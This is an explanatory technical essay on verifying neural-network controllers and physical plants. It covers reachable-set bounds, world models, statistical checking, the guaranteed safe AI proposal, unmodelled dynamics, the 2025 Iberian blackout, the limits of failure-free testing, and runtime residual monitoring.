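If a proof shows that the controller keeps the car at least 0.40 m from the wall in the model, then the recoverable margin V in the model is also at least 0.40 m, because the controller's actions form one of the plans compared to compute V.

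### How a computer bounds every possible path

The *reachable set* at a given time contains every state that the plant could be in, for all permitted starting states and disturbances. When neural networks are involved, its exact shape is usually too complicated to compute, so the computer calculates a simpler shape, often a box, that is guaranteed to contain it. If the boxes for all time steps stay clear of the failure set, the controller is safe in the model. If a box overlaps the failure set, the result is inconclusive, because the plant may never reach the overlapping part.

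*Falsification* can settle some of the open cases by searching for a run that breaks the specification. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) points out that a search that finds no such run provides no guarantee.

The simplest way to compute the boxes is *interval propagation*, which keeps only the lowest and highest possible value of each quantity. Suppose a car is within 1 m of the centre of its lane, and at each step the controller steers it back by half its deviation x. The new deviation is x − 0.5x, or half the old one. Interval propagation treats the two terms as unrelated, so it includes the case where a car 1 m to the right receives the correction meant for a car 1 m to the left, which would put it 1.5 m to the right. After ten steps, the computed bound is 58 m, although the real deviation is less than 1 mm.

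*Linear bounds* avoid this mistake by enclosing each quantity between two linear functions of the starting state. In the example, the function for the correction is exactly −0.5x, so it cancels half of x. CROWN, a widely used method, computes such functions for neural network outputs.

The formulas need some slack because neurons aren't linear. A common type, the ReLU, outputs its input when the input is positive and 0 otherwise. If the input can be anywhere from −1 to 3, the lowest straight line that stays above the output rises from 0 to 3 over that range. At an input of 0, the line allows an output of 0.75, although the neuron outputs 0. Splitting the range at 0 removes the slack, because the neuron is exactly linear on each side.

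Splitting the starting region into smaller cells has a similar effect, since it narrows every neuron's input range. But halving the region along every variable produces 16 cells for four variables and more than a million for twenty.

The slack also builds up over time, because the box that the computer draws after each step includes some states that the plant can't reach, and the computer then has to follow those states too. Bounding several steps together avoids the intermediate boxes but makes the calculation larger.

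### What current programs can handle

*Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* (Nath, Yin and Chou, 2025) puts the practical limit of these tools at controllers with a few hundred neurons, while the networks that now generate paths for robots often contain millions. Nath and colleagues therefore leave the planner unverified. They take a fixed path from it and verify a separate controller, of at most 100 neurons, that steers the robot along that path. They build a library of verified paths in advance, and the robot chooses among them to imitate the original planner. They applied this method to robots including a simulated drone with 12 state variables. The proof assumes disturbances stay within a known limit and covers only the paths in the library.

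Graphics processors have made reachable sets much faster to compute. In *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics*, Shen and Chou (2026) bounded 100 time steps of a single drone with 12 state variables in 0.14 seconds. A group of six coupled drones with 72 variables took 0.20 seconds. The position bounds for the six drones were on average 1.37 times as wide as the range covered by 100,000 simulated runs. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability would need billions of grid points for just six variables. Computing a reachable set takes less computation because the computer follows one starting region under given actions or a given controller, without finding the best action for every state.

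The tightness of the bounds depends on the plant. For a simulated arm with ten joints and 40 state variables, the bounds on its tip position were 1.8 and 2.0 times as wide as the sampled range in the two directions. Splitting the starting region into 512 cells reduced these ratios to 1.5 and 1.4, and the calculation still took 0.39 seconds. Bounding was harder over long horizons. In tests of a neural drone controller over periods up to five times longer than usual, the bounds became infinite in 42% of cases, and splitting reduced this to 24%.

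Shen and Chou also train networks to be easier to verify by adding a penalty for large reachable sets. The resulting models predicted almost as accurately as ordinary ones and had much tighter bounds. Using this penalty on the dynamics model is risky because it favours models in which deviations shrink. If the real plant amplifies deviations, a tight bound from such a model could be wrong. Shen and Chou compared the size of the computed sets with the spread of 64 runs of the true dynamics from each starting region, which is a useful check but doesn't prove that the sets contain every real path. They state that their guarantees hold for the learned dynamics.

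### A world model in place of the camera

When a controller works from images, following a set of states through one time step requires knowing which images the camera could produce in those states. No formula gives these images, so researchers train a network to generate the camera image for a given state. They call this network a world model, although in these studies it models only the camera, and the plant's motion comes from known equations.

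Earlier work used generative adversarial networks (GANs), image generators that take random numbers as an additional input. The verifier has to account for every value of those numbers, including combinations that produce images a real camera would not. In *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) removed the random input, so their model generates exactly one image for each state. During training, they also penalized the model whenever the controller acted differently on the generated image than on the real one. In a simulated braking task, the bounds on the margin were about a quarter as wide as with a GAN.

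The choice of verifier matters too. The table gives averages for the braking task over ten small starting regions and 20 time steps.

| Method | Width of the bounds on the margin | Time per region |
|---|---|---|
| Interval propagation | 1.96 | 0.13 s |
| Linear bounds, faster version | 0.62 | 1.9 s |
| Linear bounds, slower version | 0.23 | 98 s |
| Star sets, a more flexible shape than boxes | 0.21 | 149 s |

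Geng and colleagues chose the faster linear bounds because covering a whole region takes thousands of calculations. They found that the images caused 67% to 78% of the excess width on average, and the plant's dynamics caused the rest. Their program therefore splits a cell along the variable that most changes the controller's actions when the cell seems inconclusive only because its bounds are too loose. If a cell seems to contain both safe and unsafe starting states, the program splits it across the predicted boundary between them. After 800 seconds, the program had left 8% of the starting region undecided for a cart balancing a pole, compared with 27% for uniform splitting. For the braking task, it had left 56% undecided, compared with 87% for uniform splitting.

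A proof that assumes one image per state can't cover changes in lighting. In *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) add inputs to the model for physical conditions such as lighting, each with a stated range. The verifier then covers every image the model can generate within those ranges. It also allows the conditions to change at every time step, or every twentieth of a second, which makes the proof more cautious than it needs to be.

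The main test used a simulated car that had to stop before an obstacle. It divided the starting states, which covered distances up to 60 m and speeds up to 30 m/s, into 10,000 cells.

| | Earlier verifier, greyscale GAN | New verifier, greyscale GAN | New verifier, colour world model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cells proven safe | 2,669 | 6,536 | 4,677 |
| Cells with a failure found | 3,463 | 3,464 | 3,498 |
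| Cells undecided | 3,868 | 0 | 1,825 |
| Computing time (GPU-hours) | 374 | 1,043 | 550 |

Most of the undecided cells in the last column had not yet been analyzed, and Akinwande and colleagues estimate that finishing would take about 3,600 GPU-hours. These systems have far more than a few hundred neurons, but a plant with only two state variables needed weeks of computing.

Most of the failures could not have been prevented by any controller. The simulated car can brake at up to 7.93 m/s², so at speed v it needs v²/15.86 metres to stop. By this formula, V is negative in about 32% of the starting states, so no controller could have stopped the car in time from those states. The verifier found failures in about 35% of the cells, and it counts a whole cell as unsafe if a single run from it fails.

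The more accurate vision network was harder to verify. The colour result uses a convolutional network to estimate the distance, with an average error of 0.38 m. A larger attention-based network reduced the error to 0.17 m, but in ten GPU-hours the verifier proved only 10 cells safe with it, compared with 120 for the convolutional network.

The two studies also cover different uncertainties. Geng and colleagues include a range of brake strengths in the starting region but only one image per state. Akinwande and colleagues allow the image to vary but keep the braking constants fixed and assume no disturbances. In their model, a wet road could change the image but not the stopping distance. Both groups note that their guarantees apply to the system with the artificial camera, and that they have only measured how well it matches the images it replaces, which also came from simulators.

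### From the model to the plant

Suppose a verifier has proven that the car in the model stays at least 0.40 m from the wall, and the real car's position never differs from the predicted one by more than 0.25 m. The real clearance is then at least 0.40 − 0.25 = 0.15 m. If the difference could reach 0.50 m, the lower bound becomes −0.10 m, and the proof no longer rules out a collision, though the car may still miss the wall.

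The error bound has to cover the largest difference between runs at any moment, with the controller reacting to what it sees in each run. A small difference in the images can change the braking, which changes the position and so the next image. In the braking task of Geng and colleagues, the controller's commands on real and generated images differed by an average of 2.5% of full braking, or a deceleration of 0.20 to 0.25 m/s². If the difference always had the same sign, it would shift the car by 0.4 to 0.5 m in the two seconds of the test, enough to use up the whole 0.40 m. In practice the errors would partly cancel, and the controller would correct some of the rest. Geng and colleagues measured how far the paths diverged, but they report averages over 20 starting states, which can't bound the worst case. They leave a statistical bound on the divergence to future work.

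An engineer can also set a limit on the model's one-step error and include it in the proof as a disturbance, as in the worst-case calculation of V. One-step errors are easier to measure than the divergence of whole runs, and the proof then applies to any plant for which the model's error stays within the limit. But including the error makes the reachable sets larger, often much larger than the real errors require. The limit must also hold in every state the plant can visit, including those near the failure set where there are few measurements.

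If the engineer cannot derive a limit from physics, they can estimate one from paired runs, in which the model and the plant start from the same state under the same controller. Conformal prediction uses the largest gap in each pair to set a threshold. With a threshold of 0.25 m at a 5% error rate, the real clearance would be at least 0.15 m in at least 95% of new runs like the recorded ones. The proof covered every starting state in the model, but the combined claim allows up to 5% of these runs to fall short. Nath and colleagues add that data from a controlled, changing plant often violate the assumption that new runs resemble the old ones.

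For models that predict probabilities, the error also adds up over time. Let δ be the largest difference between the model's and the plant's probabilities for any set of outcomes of one step. After H steps, the two probabilities of failure can differ by at most H × δ. If a verifier proves that the model's failure probability is at most 1% over 200 steps, and δ = 0.001, the plant's failure probability could be as high as 21%.

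The position paper *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) criticises current estimates of this kind of error as conservative and often static. They assume that the data distribution stays fixed or that the agent has explored every state, and both assumptions fail once the agent learns new behaviour. In Delgrange's example, a warehouse delivery robot trained mainly in one corridor discovers a shortcut. Its model predicts that the shortcut is safe because the model has no data on the forklifts there. Delgrange proposes estimating the error separately for each part of the environment while the robot works, and treating poorly known routes as uncertified. The paper sets out a research agenda and doesn't test this proposal.

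### Statistical verification

*Statistical model checking* replaces the proof about the model with many simulated runs. An engineer chooses a tolerance ε and a confidence level 1 − δ, where δ now stands for the accepted chance of a wrong verdict. If the controller would fail in more than a fraction ε of scenarios, the probability of n independent runs without a failure is less than (1 − ε)ⁿ. For a confidence of 99%, 459 runs without a failure are enough when ε = 1%, and 4,603 when ε = 0.1%. These numbers don't depend on the size of the neural network or the number of state variables, so the method works where reachable sets would be far too loose.

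In *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment*, Curcio, Cao and Caccamo (2026) use the method during training. Their program trains a controller for a small region of starting states, tests it on new random scenarios, and adds any failures to the training set. Once the controller passes, the program enlarges the region and repeats.

For a cart balancing a pole, the final region was 6.14 times as large as one with a mathematical proof, and for a drone it was 224 times as large. These ratios compare volumes, so the same increase in width gives a larger ratio when there are more variables. With the cart's four variables, a factor of 6.14 corresponds to a region 57% wider in every direction, as does a factor of 224 for the drone if its model has the usual twelve variables. The guarantee for the larger regions is weaker, because the verified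 controller may still fail in a fraction ε of scenarios.

Curcio and colleagues also tested the controllers on a real cart and a real drone, where they outperformed the alternatives even under strong disturbances. Controllers with larger verified regions did better, so the researchers suggest using the size of the region to judge whether a controller is ready for hardware. These results are evidence that success in the simulator carries over to these two machines, but they don't put a bound on how much the simulator and the machine can differ. If every simulated road allows braking at 8 m/s², a million successful runs provide no evidence about a road that allows only 6 m/s². The engineer can vary friction between scenarios, but only after identifying it as a factor and learning its range.

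A failure found in a model is easier to use than a proof, because an engineer can often repeat the run on the plant under controlled conditions and see whether it fails there too. A proof about all runs can't be checked this way, and it applies to the plant only with a bound on the model's error.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose applying this approach to AI systems in general, including systems more intelligent than people. Dalrymple worked at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which set up a programme called Safeguarded AI to pursue the idea. The proposal has three components:

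- a *world model*, which describes mathematically how the AI system affects the world
- a *safety specification*, which defines the acceptable effects
- a *verifier*, which produces a proof or another quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification in the world model

For the car, these would be the equations of motion together with the model of the camera, the condition *l* ≥ 0, and the program that computes reachable sets. The guarantee can vary in strength. It may be a proof for all inputs, a reliable upper limit on the probability of harm, or an estimate of such a limit that improves with more computing time.

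Dalrymple and colleagues argue that tests alone can't give this level of assurance, because testers may miss a serious flaw. They note that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before releasing it, but users found ways around its safety measures within a day. They also compare AI with civil engineering, where about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better theory later reduced the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade.

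The hardest requirement is that the world model include every future effect of the system that matters to the specification. Calculations inside the model cannot confirm this, because they cannot reveal a missing variable. When the cart's encoder kept only the angle of the pole, the predictions were perfect until the cart left its track. A general AI system would act among people, markets and other machines, where nobody has equations of motion to start from. The specification is also difficult to write, because "harm" is not as easy to define as the distance to a wall. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that the existing formal definitions of harm are only proposals.

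They answer that the world model doesn't have to be exact. It can allow for more outcomes than are really possible, and it can consist of many models. If the probabilities of these models are known, the verifier weights the models by them. If they are unknown, a situation economists call *Knightian uncertainty*, the guarantee has to hold for every model in the set. For example, an engineer who knows only that the road allows a maximum deceleration between 6 and 8 m/s² can verify the controller for the whole range. This works only for quantities that someone has listed. It wouldn't have helped the car that stopped short of the wall and was then hit from behind by a lorry, because no model in the set included the lorry.

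Dalrymple and colleagues also reply that testing relies on strong assumptions too, mainly that the system will meet conditions like those in the tests. They think this assumption is likely to fail for powerful AI systems, which they expect to create new conditions by their own actions. Developers who build a model must at least write their assumptions down.

A written assumption can still be wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues illustrate quantitative analysis with two redundant components that fail independently. If two obstacle detectors each miss one obstacle in 1,000 and their failures are independent, both should miss the same obstacle only one time in a million. But if fog blinds both detectors for one obstacle in 10,000, the real rate is at least 100 times the calculated one.

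The comparison with bridges supports using theory where engineers can measure the materials and put limits on the loads. It is weaker evidence that they can adequately model an open environment. The proposal is therefore most convincing for plants with known physics and a short list of hazards, which are also where verification has succeeded so far.

### What assurance asks of a world model

In safety engineering, *assurance* is the wider task of justifying confidence that a system will be acceptably safe in its intended setting. Engineers combine proofs with tests, hazard analysis, monitoring and a structured argument. Zou (2026) argues in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, an essay from the University of York, that accurate prediction covers only part of what assurance requires. Assurance also depends on operating assumptions, limits on uncertainty, causal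 relationships and safety constraints, which most current world models do not include.

Zou particularly emphasizes causes. A model may learn that poor visibility is associated with more collisions, but an engineer needs to know what will happen to this car if visibility gets worse. The two can differ greatly. If people drive slowly in fog, recordings may show few serious crashes there, and a model trained on them could treat fog as harmless for a car that doesn't slow down. Zou also warns that one vehicle's simulator, planner and safety argument may contain different assumptions about the same uncertainty. For example, a proof that assumes the car can brake at 8 m/s² doesn't support a safety argument that has to cover roads where it can brake at only 6 m/s². Zou's remedy, *structural causal world models*, is still a proposal, and the essay includes no experiments.

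The proof for the verified braking system assumes fixed braking constants, no disturbances, a stationary obstacle and camera images within the range that the world model can generate. An assurance argument would have to add evidence that these assumptions hold. Engineers can test the brakes and compare the camera with its model before the car goes on sale, but only measurements during the drive can show whether the current road, brakes and light still fit the assumptions.

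## Failures the model does not contain

A computed margin covers only the behaviour that the model's equations can produce. For example, the car is 30 m from a wall at 20 m/s, with brakes that deliver 8 m/s². The model has no brake delay, so the controller calculates a recoverable margin of 5 m when it gives the command to brake. If the brakes respond half a second later, the car travels 10 m before it begins to slow and needs 35 m to stop. The real margin is therefore −5 m, and the car hits the wall at 8.9 m/s.

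An engineer who knows about the delay can add it to the calculation. A severed brake line is a different kind of problem because the model contains a braking rate but no brake line. The model therefore gives the same 5 m whether the line is intact or cut. With the line cut, the car can't stop at any distance, and no margin in the model measures how close the line is to breaking.

### What models leave out

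An encoder can drop a variable that the camera recorded, but many omissions result from the designers' decisions about what the model should describe. The table gives examples for the car, and in each one the model outputs a margin of 5 m.

| Omission | Example | Real recoverable margin |
|---|---|---|
| Fast dynamics | Brake force builds up with a time constant of 0.1 s | 3 m |
| Actuator delay | The brakes respond 0.5 s late | −5 m |
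| Wear | Worn pads reduce braking to 7 m/s² | 1.4 m |
| Component fault | One of two brake circuits leaks, and braking falls to 4 m/s² | −20 m |
| Interaction between protections | The battery's protection switches off the electric part of the braking, which leaves 6 m/s² | −3.3 m |
| Event outside the plant's boundary | A lorry hits the stopped car from behind | No figure, because *l* measures only the distance to the wall |

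Fast dynamics and delays are present on every run, so a careful braking test will reveal them. Wear is harder to catch because it makes old tests out of date. A component fault changes the plant suddenly, so the model's equations can become wrong after thousands of runs in which they were right.

Protections can interact even when every device works as designed. An electric car brakes partly by charging its battery, and a protective switch disconnects the battery if the charging voltage gets too high. Hard braking produces the most current, so the switch is most likely to open during an emergency stop. An engineer who tests the brakes and the battery separately won't see this interaction.

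### The small-gain condition

For fast dynamics and delays, engineers can allow for an omission without modelling it. They write the real plant's response as the model's response multiplied by (1 + Δ), where Δ is the model's relative error at each frequency ω. They don't need Δ itself, only an upper limit W(ω) on its size. The *small-gain theorem*, which George Zames published in 1966, then gives a condition under which the feedback loop stays stable:

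|T(ω)| × W(ω) < 1 at every frequency ω

T(ω) measures how strongly the modeled plant follows a command that oscillates at frequency ω. The condition means the error's effect shrinks each time it goes round the loop. The loop must also be stable when the model is exact, and the omitted dynamics must be stable by themselves.

Suppose a car parks by setting its speed to k times the remaining distance. In the model, the speed follows the command at once, which gives

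|T(ω)| = k / √(ω² + k²)

If the real car responds after a delay τ, the relative error is 2|sin(ωτ/2)|, which is never larger than ωτ. With W = ωτ, |T| × W is always less than kτ, so the loop is stable if kτ is at most 1. For a delay of half a second, this condition allows k up to 2 per second, while an exact calculation allows k up to 3.1. The small-gain condition is stricter because it covers every omission with an error below ωτ, and some of these are worse than a delay.

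Stability doesn't guarantee a positive margin. With k = 1.5, the parking car meets the stability condition, but if it starts 2 m from its target, it overshoots by about half a metre before coming back. It would hit a wall 30 cm beyond the target.

The condition also requires W at every frequency, including those too high for the recordings to show. It can't cover a severed brake line or any other complete loss of an actuator. When the plant stops responding, Δ = −1, so W must be at least 1. A controller that reaches its target exactly has |T| = 1 at zero frequency, so W|T| is no longer below 1 there.

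### Rohrs's adaptive controllers

By the early 1980s, theorists had proved that several kinds of *adaptive controller*, which adjust their own gains during operation, were stable. The proofs assumed that the designer knew the order of the plant's equations. *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (Rohrs, Valavani, Athans and Stein, 1985) examined what happens when the plant also has small, fast dynamics that the designer left out.

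Their controller was designed for a plant with one state variable:

dy/dt = −y + 2u

Here y is the output and u the action. The controller computes u = k_r r − k y from a reference signal r, and it adjusts k_r and k so that the output follows dy/dt = −3y + 3r. The correct gains are k_r = 1.5 and k = 1. To adjust k, the controller uses the rule

dk/dt = e y

where e is the difference between the actual output and the desired one. Under the one-variable model, the loop is stable for every positive k, so nothing in the theory required an upper limit.

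The simulated plant had an extra factor in its response, 229/(s² + 30s + 229) in the engineers' notation. This factor hardly affects slow signals, which it delays by about 0.13 seconds. For a fixed k, however, the full plant is stable only if

31 × 259 > 229 + 458k

so k must stay below 17. At that limit the loop oscillates at 16.1 radians per second, or about 2.6 cycles per second.

Rohrs and colleagues used the reference r = 0.3 + 1.85 sin(16.1t). At this frequency, the real plant's output moves in the opposite direction to its input, while the one-variable model's output lags its input by about a quarter of a cycle. The adjustment rule therefore moved the gains the wrong way until the loop became unstable.

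A constant reference could also cause instability if a small oscillating disturbance affected the output. The disturbance appears in both e and y, so their product is positive on average and k slowly rises. The output can look normal for a long time before k passes the limit. The 1985 paper concluded that engineers could not use these algorithms with confidence in practice.

Other researchers disputed how general that conclusion was. In a 1983 analysis of the earlier conference version, Karl Johan Åström showed that the choice of reference signal mattered. A constant reference contains too little information to determine two gains, so they can drift. A reference that keeps varying at low frequencies, where the simple model is accurate, holds the gains near good values. Petros Ioannou and Petar Kokotović proposed adding a leak to the rule, dk/dt = e y − σk, which pulls k towards zero. The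 leak stops the drift but moves k away from its correct value when there is no disturbance. Another remedy, *projection*, confines the gains to a fixed range.

These replies show that adaptive control can tolerate unmodelled dynamics if the designer supplies some of the missing knowledge. To choose a safe range for k, for example, the designer needs to know roughly where the real plant becomes unstable. The original proofs had seemed to make this knowledge unnecessary.

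### The Iberian blackout

On 28 April 2025, the power grids of Spain and Portugal collapsed in less than 90 seconds. The *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), from a panel convened by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, describes the collapse as the first overvoltage blackout of its kind. It was not an AI failure, but it is relevant because the voltages that operators monitored were still within their limits when the relays at power plants began to trip.

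Voltage in an alternating-current grid depends on *reactive power*, which flows back and forth without doing useful work and is measured in MVAr. Voltage rises when equipment supplies more reactive power and falls when equipment absorbs more. A power line absorbs reactive power when it carries a heavy current and supplies it when the current is light (Bialek, 2026, *Iberian blackout*).

Operators tracked the voltage on the 400 kV transmission network, which had an upper limit of 435 kV in Spain and 420 kV in Portugal. According to POWER's *Anatomy of a Blackout* (2026), Spanish rules required power plants to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on when they entered service. In Spain, the gap between the highest permitted voltage and the voltage at which plants could disconnect was therefore zero or 5 kV.

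The grid oscillated during two periods in the half hour before the collapse. Operators followed an agreed protocol, reducing exports to France and reconnecting power lines. This damped the oscillations but also left the lines more lightly loaded and raised the voltage. Operators had also disconnected some *shunt reactors*, devices that absorb reactive power, because the voltage had dipped during the oscillations.

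The voltage began to rise quickly at 12:32. Many Spanish wind and solar plants ran at a *fixed power factor*, so they absorbed reactive power in proportion to their output, whatever the voltage. Albustami and Taha calculate in *The Iberian Blackout* (2025) that when large plants of this kind cut their output by about 500 MW, they absorbed about 100 MVAr less. Relays then started to disconnect plants.

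| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada trips, disconnecting 355 MW |
| 12:33:16 | 727 MW disconnects near Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | 928 MW disconnects across several provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to lose synchronism with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The last alternating-current links to France disconnect |
| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link to France disconnects |

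The generation behind the Granada transformer had been absorbing 165 MVAr. Its loss raised the voltage at other plants, whose relays then disconnected them. Albustami and Taha describe this with a ratio much like the loop gain in the small-gain condition. They divide the voltage rise an event causes at a relay by the relay's remaining margin. If losing one plant raises the voltage at a neighbouring plant's relay by 2 kV and that relay has 3 kV of margin, the ratio is 0.67 and the neighbouring plant stays connected. With only 1.5 kV of margin, the ratio is 1.33, so the neighbouring plant can trip too and raise the voltage further.

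Another protection then made the overvoltage worse. As the frequency fell, automatic systems disconnected customers to restore the balance between supply and demand. Bialek points out that this also reduced the current in the lines and removed loads that absorbed reactive power, both of which pushed the voltage up. POWER reports that the defence plans worked as designed, but they were designed mainly to address threats to frequency.

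### What the grid's checks missed

Just before the Granada trip, the voltage on the 400 kV side was 417.9 kV, which is 17 kV below the Spanish limit and even below the Portuguese one. Overvoltage relays often measure the voltage inside a plant or on the lower-voltage side of a transformer. Suppose such a relay trips at 242 kV. With a transformer ratio of 1.82, 417.9 kV on the high side gives 230 kV at the relay. If an earlier adjustment for low voltage has left the ratio at 1.72, the relay measures 243 kV and trips. (These ratios are illustrative.)

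Albustami and Taha note that the usual real-time checks calculate steady transmission voltages after a possible fault but leave out the thresholds of these relays. More detailed simulations can include them, but only if engineers have the relay settings and the time to simulate each event. Rooftop solar systems were another gap, because operators could hardly observe or control them.

Planners had also counted on voltage control that may not have been available. Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish grid operator, stated that the power stations it had scheduled had enough resources for dynamic voltage control. The expert panel found that the reactive power of several conventional generators matched the required value less than 75% of the time that morning, though it did not determine whether they had broken the rules. The operator calculated the required values only afterwards, for payments and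 monthly reports, so it had no real-time measure of the shortfall.

Public evidence about the operator's own studies is incomplete. EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026) notes that the earlier reports it examined did not document which decision tools the control room had or how well they performed. It adds that the number of scheduled units able to control voltage was the lowest of 2025. The Spanish power companies Iberdrola and Endesa sponsored the review, so its emphasis on the grid operator deserves some caution, although the panel also found voltage control inadequate.

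Albustami and Taha have since built a model that includes the relays. They tested it on 185 events in four simulated grids. Of these events, 55 made further plants trip within a second. The method flagged all 55, along with five harmless events, and none of the 122 events it certified as safe caused a trip in that time. But when they used a two-second window in the smallest grid, one certified event made all four plants trip 2.4 to 2.9 seconds after it began. An uncertainty of one percentage point in the relay thresholds also removed nearly every certificate in the three larger grids. With measurements from the transmission side alone, 98% of plants had too little data to conclude whether they were safe.

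Investigators disagree about how foreseeable the blackout was. The UK Energy Research Centre's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026) argues that the conditions should not have been unexpected or unmanageable. It adds that the Spanish operator had identified the lack of voltage control by renewable plants and was waiting for the regulator to approve new rules. Bialek attributes the collapse to "overlooked interactions" and warns of "unknown unknowns" as power electronics replace conventional generators. Albustami and Taha argue that the exact sequence was hard to predict but the weaknesses behind it were visible. This distinction matters for prevention because engineers could have checked relay margins without predicting the sequence.

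### Preparing for omissions in advance

*Hazard analysis* is a systematic search for ways a system can fail. In failure modes and effects analysis, engineers go through the components one by one and ask what would happen if each failed. For the car, they would find the severed brake line and add a second brake circuit. Checking single components can miss interactions, and checking combinations quickly becomes impractical. A system with 100 components has 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three.

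In Nancy Leveson's system-theoretic process analysis, analysts instead ask when each control action would be dangerous. Disconnecting a plant when voltage is high protects its equipment but endangers the grid if the plant is absorbing reactive power. An analyst who asked that question could have found the mechanism of the cascade without predicting its path. The result still depends on which actions and hazards the analysts consider.

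*Fault injection* means deliberately causing a failure to test the response. An engineer might delay the brake signal by half a second, or close a valve to imitate a cut line, and check whether the car still stops. This can reveal consequences that nobody predicted, but only for faults that someone chose to inject. In a simulator, it can reveal only consequences that the simulator can represent.

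Loose bounds can protect against omissions that nobody has listed. Suppose an engineer allows for slippery roads by assuming that a car brakes at 5 m/s², although it brakes at 8 m/s² in tests. At 20 m/s, the car then starts to brake 40 m from a wall. Its real stopping distance is 25 m, so if an unknown delay of half a second adds 10 m, the car still stops 5 m from the wall. Like any worst-case bound, this one makes the car drive more slowly.

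A limit helps only if it applies to the quantity that causes the failure. Lowering Spain's voltage limit from 435 to 420 kV would have put it at least 15 kV below the level at which plants were allowed to disconnect. But the Granada transformer tripped when its high-side voltage was 417.9 kV, which even the lower limit would have permitted.

Engineers can also use past failures to decide how much reserve to keep. Continental Europe's grid keeps 3,000 MW of fast reserve for sudden losses of generation. Spain lost less than that, just over 2,500 MW, before it began to lose synchronism, but this reserve covers power shortages and doesn't control voltage. Red Eléctrica reported that *inertia*, the energy stored in heavy rotating generators, was above the recommended level, and UKERC quotes the panel's finding that even much more of it would not have kept Spain and Portugal synchronised.

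The reserve must also act in time. When the voltage began its final rise, Spain had connected only about 58% of its shunt reactor capacity, and operators had to switch in the rest by hand. The panel considered manual control too slow for the last 38 seconds. In one of Albustami and Taha's simulated cascades, 73 MVAr of fast absorption prevented every trip within the one-second window, while 400 MVAr of manually switched reactors contributed nothing.

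### The limits of failure-free testing

A long test without failures seems to cover causes that nobody has thought of, because it counts any failure whatever its cause. But the evidence it provides is weaker than it appears. If failures occur independently at a constant rate λ per hour, the probability of none in T hours is

P(no failure) = e^(−λT)

If a controller fails on average once per 1,000 hours, it has a 5% chance (e⁻³) of running for 3,000 hours without a failure. A test of 3,000 failure-free hours therefore shows, with 95% confidence, only that failures occur no more than about once per 1,000 hours. A car driven one hour a day could still fail roughly every three years.

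Halving the failure rate to be demonstrated doubles the required test time. Showing that failures occur at most once per million hours takes 3 million failure-free hours, or 342 years with one car. A fleet of 1,000 identical cars could accumulate those hours in 125 days. For one failure per billion hours, a common target for catastrophic failures in airliners, the same fleet would need 342 years. Butler and Finelli argued in 1993 that testing can't establish such low failure rates for life-critical software.

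Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini made a related point in the same year. If 3,000 hours without a failure are the only evidence about the failure rate, the chance of at least one failure in the next 3,000 hours is about 50%.

These calculations assume that conditions stay the same. A software update can introduce a new fault, so hours of operation before the update may no longer count in full. Wear also makes the failure rate rise with age.

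Some tests are too disruptive to perform. *Spain's competition regulator denounces Red Eléctrica for coordination failures* (González, 2026) reports the regulator's warning that nobody has ever fully tested the process for restoring Spain's electricity supply after a blackout. POWER notes that in April 2025, attempts to restart the grid locally failed in several regions, and operators had to re-energise those regions from neighbouring areas.

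### Whether unknown failures can be bounded

Some people argue that failures missing from the model can still be bounded, because an engineer can estimate how often a system fails without knowing why. Insurers do this with large fleets. A statistical method that I. J. Good published in 1953, building on work by Alan Turing, also estimates how often new kinds of event will appear. If a fleet has had 1,000 incidents, and 12 kinds of incident have occurred exactly once, the chance that the next incident will be of a new kind is about 12 in 1,000.

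Physical limits can also reduce the harm a failure does, whatever its cause. A car weighing 1,500 kg has 300 kilojoules of kinetic energy at 20 m/s and 75 kilojoules at 10 m/s. Limiting the car to 10 m/s instead of 20 m/s therefore removes three quarters of the energy it could bring to a collision, whether the collision results from a delay, a cut brake line or a software error.

Sceptics reply that such estimates assume the future will resemble the past. The blackout is a good example, because the growing share of wind and solar power had changed how the grid behaved. Even if the grid had not changed, its record would have been weak evidence. Twenty years without an overvoltage blackout would show, with 95% confidence, only that such blackouts happen no more than about once every seven years on average. Because a national grid is a single system, engineers also can't gather experience faster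 by running many copies of it.

Limits on consequences also depend on assumptions. A car's speed limiter has to work, and even then it cannot reduce the energy of a lorry that hits the car from behind.

The case for a numerical bound is therefore strongest for large fleets of similar machines in stable conditions, with failures frequent enough to count. It is weak for a unique plant whose equipment is changing, because a low estimated failure rate may only mean that the conditions that cause failures haven't occurred yet. An engineer there can still limit the possible damage and leave a wide margin, but has no sound basis for assigning a small probability to the failures the model omits.

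## Checking the model during operation and switching to a backup

A controller can check its model during operation by comparing each prediction with the next measurement. This can reveal a failure that the model leaves out, because the plant then moves differently from the prediction. If the difference, called the prediction residual, exceeds a threshold, the controller treats the model as unreliable. It then needs a backup that can control the plant.

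### Residuals and thresholds

Suppose a car brakes as hard as it can. Its model predicts a deceleration of 8 m/s², but the road allows only 6 m/s². The real speed exceeds the predicted speed by 0.2 m/s after a tenth of a second, 0.4 m/s after two tenths and 0.6 m/s after three. With ten checks a second, a threshold of 0.3 m/s will usually catch the error at the second check, and a threshold of 0.5 m/s at the third.

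The lower threshold saves a tenth of a second but produces far more false alarms. If the speedometer has independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 m/s, noise alone will exceed 0.3 m/s about 97 times an hour and 0.5 m/s about once every two days. The residual also depends on where the prediction starts. If the model starts again from each new reading, the residual averages only 0.2 m/s and usually stays below both thresholds.

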